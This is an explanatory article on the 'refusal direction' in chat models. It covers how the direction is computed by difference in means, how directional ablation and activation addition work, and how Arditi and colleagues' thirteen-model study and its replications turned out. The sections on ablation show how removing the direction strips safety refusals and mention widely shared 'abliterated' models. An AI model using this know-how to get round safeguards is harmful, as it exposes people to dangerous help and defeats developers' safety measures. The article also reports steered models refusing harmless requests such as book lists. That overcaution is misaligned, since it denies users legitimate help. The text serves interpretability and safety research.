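# The refusal direction in chat models: how it is found, where the result replicates and where it fails

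## What a refusal direction is and how it is measured

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to continue text. Further training turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions but refuses some of them, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined thirteen openly available chat models and found in each one a single vector, a list of numbers in the model's internal state, that controls refusal. When they removed the vector's direction from the internal state, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the vector, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

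The refusal direction is a vector calculated by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average internal state on harmful ones. It is named for the effect of changing it. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple English name.

### Inside a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

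The models in question are all transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. For each token a transformer keeps one vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers: 18 in the shallowest model that Arditi and colleagues studied, 80 in the deepest. Each layer does two jobs. First its attention heads look at the vectors of the current and all earlier tokens, give each a weight, and carry information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's vector. Then an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network) transforms each token's vector on its own, without sight of the others. In symbols, for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

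$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This leaves out some details, such as how the model encodes word order and rescales vectors. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer. An experimenter can also add a vector partway through the model, which is the same kind of operation a layer performs. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score per vocabulary item, then converts those scores into probabilities.

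A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the values in the residual stream on a particular run, so they differ with every prompt.

Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The tokens between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. They are the natural place to look for signs of whether the model will refuse. Because they are identical for every request, any difference in their activations between two prompts must come from earlier tokens. Attention can carry information from those earlier tokens to the last one, which is why *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reads activations there. The model also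 computes the first word of its answer at the last post-instruction token, and refusals tend to begin in the same few ways.

### Why a concept might be a direction

A vector of three numbers represents a point in three-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector of four thousand numbers does the same in a space with four thousand dimensions, where lengths and angles can still be calculated. A vector's direction is the way its arrow points, regardless of its length.

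The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from male to female anywhere in the space. The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is a point, and its distance along each of thousands of directions measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present.

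*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that "linear" can refer to: a simple linear classifier can read the concept off the activations, moving the activations along a direction changes what the model writes, and the activations are sums of such directions. The first claim can hold without the second, since a classifier may pick up on information that the model never uses. The refusal experiments are mostly about the second claim.

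Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, transformers arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which suits their repeating order. The weak version has plenty of support, but results generalize poorly from one case to another. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier told black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy and "my stones" from "your stones" with 99% accuracy, so the result depended on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and data. Finding a refusal direction in one chat model is therefore weak evidence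 about other chat models.

### The difference in means

Take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones; Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer $l$ and a chosen post-instruction token $i$. Average each group separately and subtract:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r = \mu - \nu$$

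The length of the vector $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$, which keeps only the direction.

Suppose each activation had three numbers instead of several thousand, with a harmful mean of (4, 1, 0) and a harmless mean of (1, 1, 4). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r$ = (3, 0, −4). Its length is the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). The middle number is the same in both means, so it cancels. The method works because differences between prompts that are unrelated to harm, such as topic, length and wording, tend to cancel in the averages, leaving the systematic differences between the two groups.

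The method's weak point is that $r$ reflects every systematic difference between the harmful and harmless requests. If the harmful requests were also longer or blunter, $r$ would partly reflect length and bluntness.

The recipe gives one candidate vector for each pair of layer and post-instruction token. The refusal direction is the candidate that works best on held-out prompts, judged by how much refusal changes when an experimenter changes that vector. The chosen layer and token vary between models. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026), which applies the same recipe to newer models, selects layer 15 and the last token in Gemma 2 2B, and layer 20 and the eighth token from the end in Qwen 3 8B.

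*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already used the difference in means to look for a direction that separates true from false statements. The usual tool was logistic regression, which fits a classifier to the two groups, and Marks and Tegmark pointed out a problem with it. If an unrelated feature has a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, the classifier tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. This improves classification, but the tilted vector is no longer the direction of truth. The difference in means does not tilt, because the unrelated feature averages out.

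Logistic regression and difference in means then classified about equally well, but their results differed when Marks and Tegmark used the vectors to change the model's behaviour. They took directions from statements about which cities lie in which countries and added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes the model treat false statements exactly as it treats true ones, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58.

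*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chat model behaviours, including refusal. Turner and colleagues had earlier used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts in a much smaller model, with erratic results. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite, so subtracting them cancelled nearly everything else. They then multiplied the average difference by a chosen factor and added it to every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without the vector, 0.86 when they added it and 0.56 when they subtracted it. Arditi and colleagues,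 whose co-authors include Panickssery, credit her with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction. They note that this vector changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in longer free text.

*Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, a 2023 post by Nora Belrose for the research group EleutherAI, gives a mathematical reason for the method's success. Belrose considers a case where the experimenter's labels only loosely match the concept the model uses. The model reads its own concept linearly, as $\beta \cdot x$ plus a constant, with unknown weights $\beta$. (The dot product $\beta \cdot x$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors.) Belrose's only assumption about $\beta$ is that this reading predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess would.

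It follows that $\beta \cdot r$ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the average reading would be no higher for the first group than for the second, and under any of the usual convex loss functions a constant guess would do at least as well. Adding a step $u$ of length one to the activations changes the reading by $\beta \cdot u$. The component of $\beta$ along $r$ is positive, but the component perpendicular to $r$ can have any direction and size. If $u$ also has a component perpendicular to $r$, some possible $\beta$ will make the reading fall, so only a step in the direction of $r$ raises the reading for every possible $\beta$.

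In the toy example, let $\beta$ be (−1, 0, −1). Then $\beta \cdot r$ = −3 + 4 = 1, so the assumption can hold. The two means differ most visibly in the first and third numbers, but a step along the first number only, (1, 0, 0), lowers the reading by 1. A step along $\hat{r}$ raises it by 0.2.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and an effect of 0.2 is small. It also assumes a linear readout, but the layers above the edited one are nonlinear. A step along $\beta$ itself would work better, but $\beta$ is unknown. The argument still gives a reason to prefer this crude subtraction to more sophisticated fits when the labels are doubtful, as labels of "harmful" certainly are.

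### Adding the direction and taking it out

Activation addition puts the vector into the residual stream at the one layer it came from, at every token position:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r$$

In the example, adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives (1, 1, 4) + (3, 0, −4) = (4, 1, 0), the harmful mean. The addition therefore moves harmless requests, on average, to where harmful requests are. Researchers often multiply $r$ by an adjustable strength $c$, as *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) does. A positive $c$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one away from it.

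Directional ablation removes the component along $\hat{r}$ and leaves everything else as it was:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

The projection of the activation (5, 2, 1) onto $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0, −0.8), or how far it extends in that direction, is 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2. The component to remove is 2.2 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (1.32, 0, −1.76), and subtracting it leaves (3.68, 2, 2.76). The new projection is 0.6 × 3.68 − 0.8 × 2.76 = 0, as expected.

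Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer, both before and after the attention step, and at every token. It makes sense for ablation to cover more layers than addition, because a component removed at one layer might come back at the next if a head or MLP layer there writes it again. A vector added at one layer persists because later layers add to the stream without erasing it.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation subtracts each activation's own projection onto $\hat{r}$. An activation with no component along $\hat{r}$ therefore does not change under ablation.

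| Vector | Before | Projection on $\hat{r}$ | Cosine similarity with $r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (4, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 0.58 | (2.56, 1, 1.92) |
| Harmless mean | (1, 1, 4) | −2.6 | −0.61 | (2.56, 1, 1.92) |
| One activation | (5, 2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.40 | (3.68, 2, 2.76) |

The first two rows end at the same point because the two means differ by exactly $r$. Removing the direction of $r$ therefore always makes the means coincide at the layer and token where the experimenter measured them. Belrose's result then implies that no linear classifier there can predict the experimenter's two labels better than a constant guess. A follow-up post from EleutherAI extends the worst-case argument from adding a concept to erasing one.

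Cosine similarity, in the fourth column, measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (5, 2, 1) it is 2.2 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.40. Researchers use it to track how strongly a prompt expresses the refusal direction and to check whether vectors found by different methods are the same direction. Values need careful interpretation in a space of thousands of dimensions, because two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016 above or below 0.

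Two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 would have little in common, even though that value is far above chance. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports cosines of 0.01 to 0.20 between the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues and one built with the multiple-choice recipe of Panickssery and colleagues. Both are called "refusal vectors", but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

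### Scoring the replies

Arditi and colleagues use two scores to judge whether a model refused after an intervention. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot", in any capitalisation and anywhere in the text. The safety score is the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 labels safe. Llama Guard 2 is a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful content.

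Both scores can mislead. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a model with its refusal direction removed answered that there is none and explained why the Earth is round. The refusal score counts this harmless reply as compliance because it contains no stock phrase. A reply can also open with a stock phrase and then supply what the user asked for, in which case it counts as a refusal even though the safety score marks it unsafe. Because the phrase can appear anywhere, a helpful draft of a condolence letter containing "I am sorry for your loss" would also count as a refusal. Broken or meaningless text counts as compliance, and a safety classifier would probably not flag it.

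For harmful requests, the evidence is convincing when both scores fall together. A fall in the refusal score alone could mean that the model has started to answer, that it now declines in other words, or that it has stopped making sense. Phrase lists also detect refusals better in some models than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* combined keywords with an automatic test of what a sentence implies, found that this undercounted a Mistral model's refusals, and switched to a language model as judge, which put the starting refusal rate at 52%. Many later papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Unlike the refusal score, it rises when the model complies more often, and its accuracy depends on the judge used.

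Arditi and colleagues score 100 prompts per condition, which gives a standard error of five percentage points when the true rate is 50% and about two when it is 5%. Sampling error that small can't explain a drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, but it could explain a ten-point difference between two methods.

### Necessary, sufficient, and compared with what

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. In this kind of experiment, something is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Researchers test necessity by ablating the direction on harmful requests, and sufficiency by adding it on harmless ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same distinction for a related technique, in which researchers copy activations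 from one run of a model into another. Activations are sufficient for a behaviour if copying them in restores it, and necessary if overwriting them breaks it.

A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. If a chat model had two independent routes to refusal, adding the vector for one would make it refuse, but ablating that vector would not stop it from refusing, since the other route would still work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this kind of redundancy in networks. A direction can also be necessary for refusal only because the model needs it for general abilities, such as understanding English. An ablation result therefore only counts if the model still behaves normally on harmless requests.

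*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals and that several distinct directions do it about equally well, so calling a direction "necessary" does not mean it is unique.

Comparing the modified model with an untouched copy cannot show that the choice of vector mattered. Any large enough intervention might disrupt the model, and that disruption may look like compliance on harmful prompts or refusal on harmless ones. Random directions are the natural control. The experimenter draws a random vector with the same length as $r$, applies it in the same way, and checks whether refusal changes. If it does, the original result came from the size of the intervention.

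The random-direction control is a stricter test for addition than for ablation. Adding a random vector as long as $r$ changes an activation by as much as adding $r$ does. But a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given activation, so ablating it removes very little (about 1.6% of the activation's length at 4,096 dimensions), and we would expect the model to behave much as before. A better control for ablation is a direction along which the activations vary.

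The hardest control is a direction that represents something else, because adding it can have a similar effect to adding the direction being studied. Marks and Tegmark built one from text with no factual content, using only whether the last word was a likely or an unlikely continuation. It classified truth poorly, but when added to LLaMA-2-13B it scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true, close to the 0.77 of the direction built from the city statements. They suggest this may be because likely and true go together in the statements they tested on. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar effect on refusal. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and across the models tested such shifts correlated with the overlap between the added vector and the refusal direction.

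## The original experiment on thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues were originally looking for a circuit, the particular attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful request into a refusal. In a preview of their results posted in April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they explain that the usual tracing methods gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight into refusal. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that once this feature is present the model writes in a "should refuse" mode.

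If this is right, erasing the feature should stop a model refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Earlier work had tested parts of these predictions. In 2023 Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, but they did not report results for removing refusal. Panickssery and colleagues' vector did not stop models refusing in open-ended replies. The full paper, released in June 2024 and later published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested both predictions on free text in thirteen models.

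Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented under the preview post that the direction had been a fallback idea. He hadn't thought the paper was a big deal, because he already believed that most concepts were single directions. The technique spread further than he expected, and by his count about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which refers to an adaptation of it.

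### Models and prompts

The thirteen models belong to five families from 2023 and 2024: Qwen from Alibaba (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi from 01.AI (6 and 34 billion), Gemma from Google (2 and 7 billion), and Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion) from Meta. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse from example replies. Gemma and the Llama models also went through preference optimization, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer. The experiment covered several families because a result in just one could come from that company's training recipe. However, all thirteen are open-weight transformers of broadly similar design, and none is a reasoning model.

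The 128 harmful requests used to calculate the vector come from three public collections for testing chat model safety: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and the 2023 TDC competition. Another 32 harmful requests, used only to choose between candidate vectors, come from the HarmBench benchmark. Equal numbers of harmless requests for both steps come from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 everyday instructions written by a language model. For the main test, the team used 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment, disinformation and privacy, and 100 new harmless requests from Alpaca. They removed any requests that appeared in more than one of these sets.

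Most requests in both sets are short, direct instructions, so the subtraction should largely remove the effect of their form. But Alpaca contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The resulting vector could therefore reflect how harmful a request is or how harmful it sounds. It could also reflect refusal, since the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones.

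### Choosing one vector from hundreds

The difference in means gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. Llama-3 has five post-instruction tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers, has 160 candidates, and the 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, has 400.

To compare candidates, the team needed a measure of refusal that was cheap to compute. Each candidate calls for 96 runs of the model (32 harmful prompts with the vector ablated, 32 harmless prompts with it added and 32 harmless prompts with it ablated), which comes to more than 15,000 runs for Llama-3 8B. Having the model write a reply of up to 512 tokens each time would have been very slow. So the team looked only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Refusals in each model family tend to open with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot"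 or the "As" of "As an AI". The team added up the probability on those tokens and converted the total to log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The metric is 0 when the opening tokens of a refusal have a combined probability of 50%, about 2.9 when they have 95% and about −2.9 when they have 5%. It is only a proxy for refusal, because a reply that begins "I recommend" counts towards refusal and a refusal that begins "Unfortunately" does not.

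To choose the vector, the team ablated each candidate and averaged the metric over the 32 harmful validation prompts. They selected the candidate with the lowest average, called the bypass score, among those that met the three conditions below.

Adding the vector must cause refusal. The induce score is the average refusal metric on the 32 harmless validation prompts when the vector is added. It must be above 0, meaning that a refusal is more likely than not. Without this condition, the selected vector could be necessary for refusal but not sufficient.

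Removing the vector must barely change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. This condition excludes vectors whose removal stops refusal by damaging the model. The team ran the model on the harmless validation prompts with and without ablation and compared the next-token probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average must be below 0.1. For example, if a model gave one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and ablation changed these to 72% and 28%, the divergence would be about 0.098.

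The selection procedure excludes vectors from the last fifth of the layers, because the residual stream increasingly encodes the next word towards the end of a transformer. A vector from those layers might be little more than the direction for the word "I". Ablating it would prevent the model from starting with "I cannot" without changing whatever led it to refuse, yet the vector would score very well on a metric based only on the first token.

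*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reuses this rule, with the same three thresholds, on models compressed to run on less hardware. The rule selects the vector that best removes refusal, but that vector only has to meet a minimum threshold for causing refusal.

### Where the direction turned up

The chosen layers vary considerably. The table covers the smallest model in each family and the three models of about 70 billion parameters.

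| Model | Layer chosen | Total layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 63% |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% |

In three models of nearly the same size, each with 80 layers, the directions came from about a quarter, a third and three quarters of the way through, so size alone doesn't predict the layer. Qwen 72B is the odd case because its best candidate came from layer 62. The rule excludes layers from 64 upwards, where a vector may stand for particular output words, so Qwen 72B's result is a reasonable place to start challenging the general claim.

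The table is only limited evidence of where refusal "happens" in a model. A vector written at one layer stays in the residual stream at later layers, so neighbouring layers tend to produce similar candidates, and a small difference in bypass score can decide between them. The selected layer is the one where 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts happened to give the most effective vector, but refusal may be determined many layers earlier.

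The token position used also varies by model. According to the preview post, the last token worked well for most models, but other post-instruction tokens worked better for some. In both Llama-3 models, the chosen vector comes from the first of the five post-instruction tokens, the marker that ends the user's turn.

Llama-3 70B only just met the condition on inducing refusal. Its score was 0.126 in log-odds, or a probability of about 53% that the reply starts like a refusal. That score is an average over only 32 harmless prompts, so a different sample might have put the same vector below zero, and the rule would then have discarded it. The evidence that one vector can both remove and induce refusal is therefore weaker for this model than for the others. Another candidate might have been much better at inducing refusal, since the rule chose the one that was best at removing it.

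### What the search does to the claim

Picking the best of 160 or 400 vectors by their scores on 32 prompts may favor one that scored well by luck, and its score will then overstate how well it works. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this in the usual way, by testing the chosen vector on 100 new requests from a collection that had played no part in the choice. The vector still turned almost every refusal into an answer, so the effect was not a product of the search.

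Because the search selected one direction from a set of candidates, the result shows only that at least one candidate in each model controls refusal. A difference in means calculated at an arbitrary layer may not have the same effect, and the selected direction may not be the only one that controls refusal.

The search also returns only vectors that lower the refusal metric when ablated and raise it above zero when added, so part of the conclusion is true by construction. The empirical findings are that the search returned a vector for all thirteen models, when it could have failed to find one, and that effects the team had selected for using a single token carried over to whole replies.

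The preview post contains a cleaner test of addition than the final paper does. For the post, the team chose the vector only for how well removing it stopped refusal, so adding it might not have caused refusal, but it did. In the final paper, the induce score had already screened out vectors that failed to cause refusal when added.

The original experiment does not report a control with random directions. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, added one on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal, while ablating a random vector of the same length did not. This control is easy to pass because ablating a random direction removes very little of any activation. A more demanding control would give random vectors the same advantage as the real candidates by drawing 160 of them, applying the same selection rule and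 testing the one selected.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for controls of this kind. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while it was in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that some of its brain regions predicted social emotions. According to the paper, several common interpretability methods, including some causal ones, likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It therefore recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. A network with random weights does not refuse anything, so the most extreme version of this problem can't arise for refusal, but the advice still applies. The most important alternative here is that the vector represents harm or danger, and that refusal follows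 from it.

### Refusal removed and refusal induced

With no intervention, the thirteen models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests. When the team ablated the direction at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply in every model and unsafe replies became common. In Llama-3 8B the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

Only one reply in a hundred contained a stock refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard 2 classified fifteen as safe. So at least fourteen replies contained neither a stock phrase nor anything the classifier flagged as harmful. Some may have been refusals in other words, and others may have been harmless answers like the one about the flat Earth. The classifier labelled the other 85 replies unsafe, which rules out ablation having mostly produced gibberish or politer refusals. Llama Guard 2 takes the request as input along with the reply,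 so an alarming request might lead it to label a vague reply unsafe. This effect is limited, though, because the requests were the same before and after ablation, and the classifier had labelled 97 of the original replies safe.

Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector at its own layer instead of ablating it. They found that this also removes refusal but disturbs the model more on ordinary text. The toy vectors from the previous section show why. Ablation moves the harmless mean, (1, 1, 4), to (2.56, 1, 1.92), where its projection on the refusal direction is zero. Subtraction moves it to (−2, 1, 8), changing the projection from −2.6 to −7.6. Harmless activations already lie on the "do not refuse" side, and subtracting the vector pushes them further out, to a region where activations rarely or never fall in normal use.

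For the opposite test, the team added the vector at the layer it came from, at every token, while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. Models that had answered almost all of these requests now refused them. When asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B said it could not help because doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it wrote that gamification is addictive and should have no place in teaching.

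Adding the vector does more than put "I cannot" at the start of these replies. The rest of the text treats the topic as dangerous and gives reasons, though nothing in the request is dangerous. This is at least as consistent with a direction that represents harm, which the models are trained to refuse, as with one that represents the decision to refuse. The gamification reply also contains none of the most familiar refusal phrases, so the refusal score may understate the effect of adding the vector.

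The preview used a slightly different form of addition, in which the team set each activation's projection on the refusal direction to the average value for harmful prompts instead of shifting every activation by the same amount. The models refused the harmless requests under both versions, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the exact arithmetic.

### Whether the rest of the model survives

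To check whether ablation had damaged the models' general abilities, the team first made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no component could write along the direction. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, this edit has the same effect as removing the direction at every step of every run. The team then compared the edited models with the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

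On these tests, the edited models scored about as well as the originals, with differences mostly within the 99% confidence intervals. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were the exceptions. These results make the necessity claim credible because a model that solves mathematics problems as well as before can still understand requests and write coherent answers.

Accuracy fell consistently after the edit on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse, and that earlier researchers saw the same drop when they removed refusal by further training. The direction may contribute to a broader caution about dubious claims as well as to refusal, or models may answer such questions more accurately when they can decline to endorse anything.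 The TruthfulQA results don't establish which explanation is right. They do show that the abstract's claim of "minimal effect on other capabilities" is true of mathematics and general knowledge but less true of questions where caution may help a model answer accurately.

### Llama-2 and its system prompt

The first clear failure in the paper appears on HarmBench, where the team tested how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests, as judged by the benchmark's own classifier. Before the edit, the Llama-2 models complied with almost none of the requests and the Qwen models with fewer than one in ten. Unlike in the main test, the team ran each model both with and without its default system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation to set the model's general behaviour.

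| Edited model | Complied, with system prompt | Complied, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt removed most of the edit's effect in all three Llama-2 models and almost none of it in the Qwen models. Out of 159 requests, the results with and without the system prompt differed by 91 for Llama-2 7B and by 7 for Qwen 7B, and a difference of 7 could easily be noise.

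Llama-2's default prompt is a long paragraph of instructions to be safe, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. The comparison may therefore be unfair, since any model might refuse again if instructed to be safe.

The team therefore tried twelve system prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model of each family. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points across the prompts. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The default prompts therefore don't explain the difference between the models. Llama-2 complied with 22.6% of requests under its own default prompt, which is fairly typical of the twelve, and Qwen stayed near its usual rate under all of them. Llama-2's compliance also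 depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, since a standard deviation that large means at least one prompt left compliance either below about 8% or above about 52%.

The follow-up does not explain why the two families respond so differently. Llama-2 may give more weight to system prompts than Qwen does, in which case refusing under a safety prompt is a way of following instructions, like answering in French when told to. Or Llama-2's safety training may have linked system prompts to refusal in a way that Qwen's did not. The refusal direction may also change when a system prompt comes first, so that a vector measured in one setting misses part of the refusal in another. Compliance rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

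The preview post describes a related study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) of how system prompts change a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The prompts barely altered the separation between the two groups, but they moved the activations along a different direction, which affected the tendency to refuse more directly. If the same holds for Llama-2, then the system prompt affects refusal through a mechanism that the edit doesn't block.

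The edited model can't write anything along the refusal direction, at any layer or token, so whatever made Llama-2 7B decline when the system prompt was present did not act through that direction. The edited model failed to comply with 20.1% of requests even without the system prompt. Adding the prompt raised that figure by 57 percentage points, through some other mechanism. A single direction was enough in every model to account for refusals triggered by a harmful request alone, but in Llama-2 it was not enough to account for refusals that follow the system prompt's instructions.

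### The limits the team stated

Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof. It shows that such a direction exists, but they did not try to work out the best way to find it. They say that their method is probably not optimal and relies on heuristics. These include the difference in means itself, the hand-picked opening tokens and the round-number thresholds. *COSMIC* (2025), a later paper on finding refusal directions, keeps the same kind of candidates but ranks them by cosine similarity between activations, so it needs no list of refusal tokens. It also selects a vector separately for removing refusal and for adding it. Separate selection would suit a model like Llama-3 70B, where the vector that was best at removing refusal was barely adequate at adding it.

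They also warn that the result may not extend to models they did not test, particularly larger, proprietary or later ones. The preview post had already explained that developers may train future chat models by other methods. They report several measures of whether a model still writes coherently because they consider each one flawed in some way.

The last limitation the team lists is that they do not know what the direction represents. The preview includes a plot of activations at the last token, reduced to their main axes of variation, in which harmful and harmless requests separate along the first axis alone. After a certain layer, that axis coincides with the difference in means. The team called this strong evidence that refusal is a one-dimensional subspace, which claims too much. The points are labelled by whether the request is harmful, so the plot shows only that harmful requests differ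 from harmless ones mainly along one line. The evidence that the model uses that line to refuse comes from the interventions.

Zou and colleagues had already found that their harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B still classified requests correctly after the researchers appended text designed to get past the model's safety training, even though the model then refused much less often. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the post-instruction tokens, and found that changing one is not equivalent to changing the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also covered refusals of requests that are not harmful, such as those that are too vague or that the model has no means of carrying out. It calculated a separate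 direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ.

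## Repeating the experiment on smaller and newer models

The thirteen original models are all dense transformers, in which every token passes through the same MLP weights. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models with as few as half a billion parameters, on newer releases, and on designs that replace the MLP layer or attention. Most of these researchers found a direction that changes refusal, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some models refused too rarely for the results to be conclusive.

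### One small reproduction

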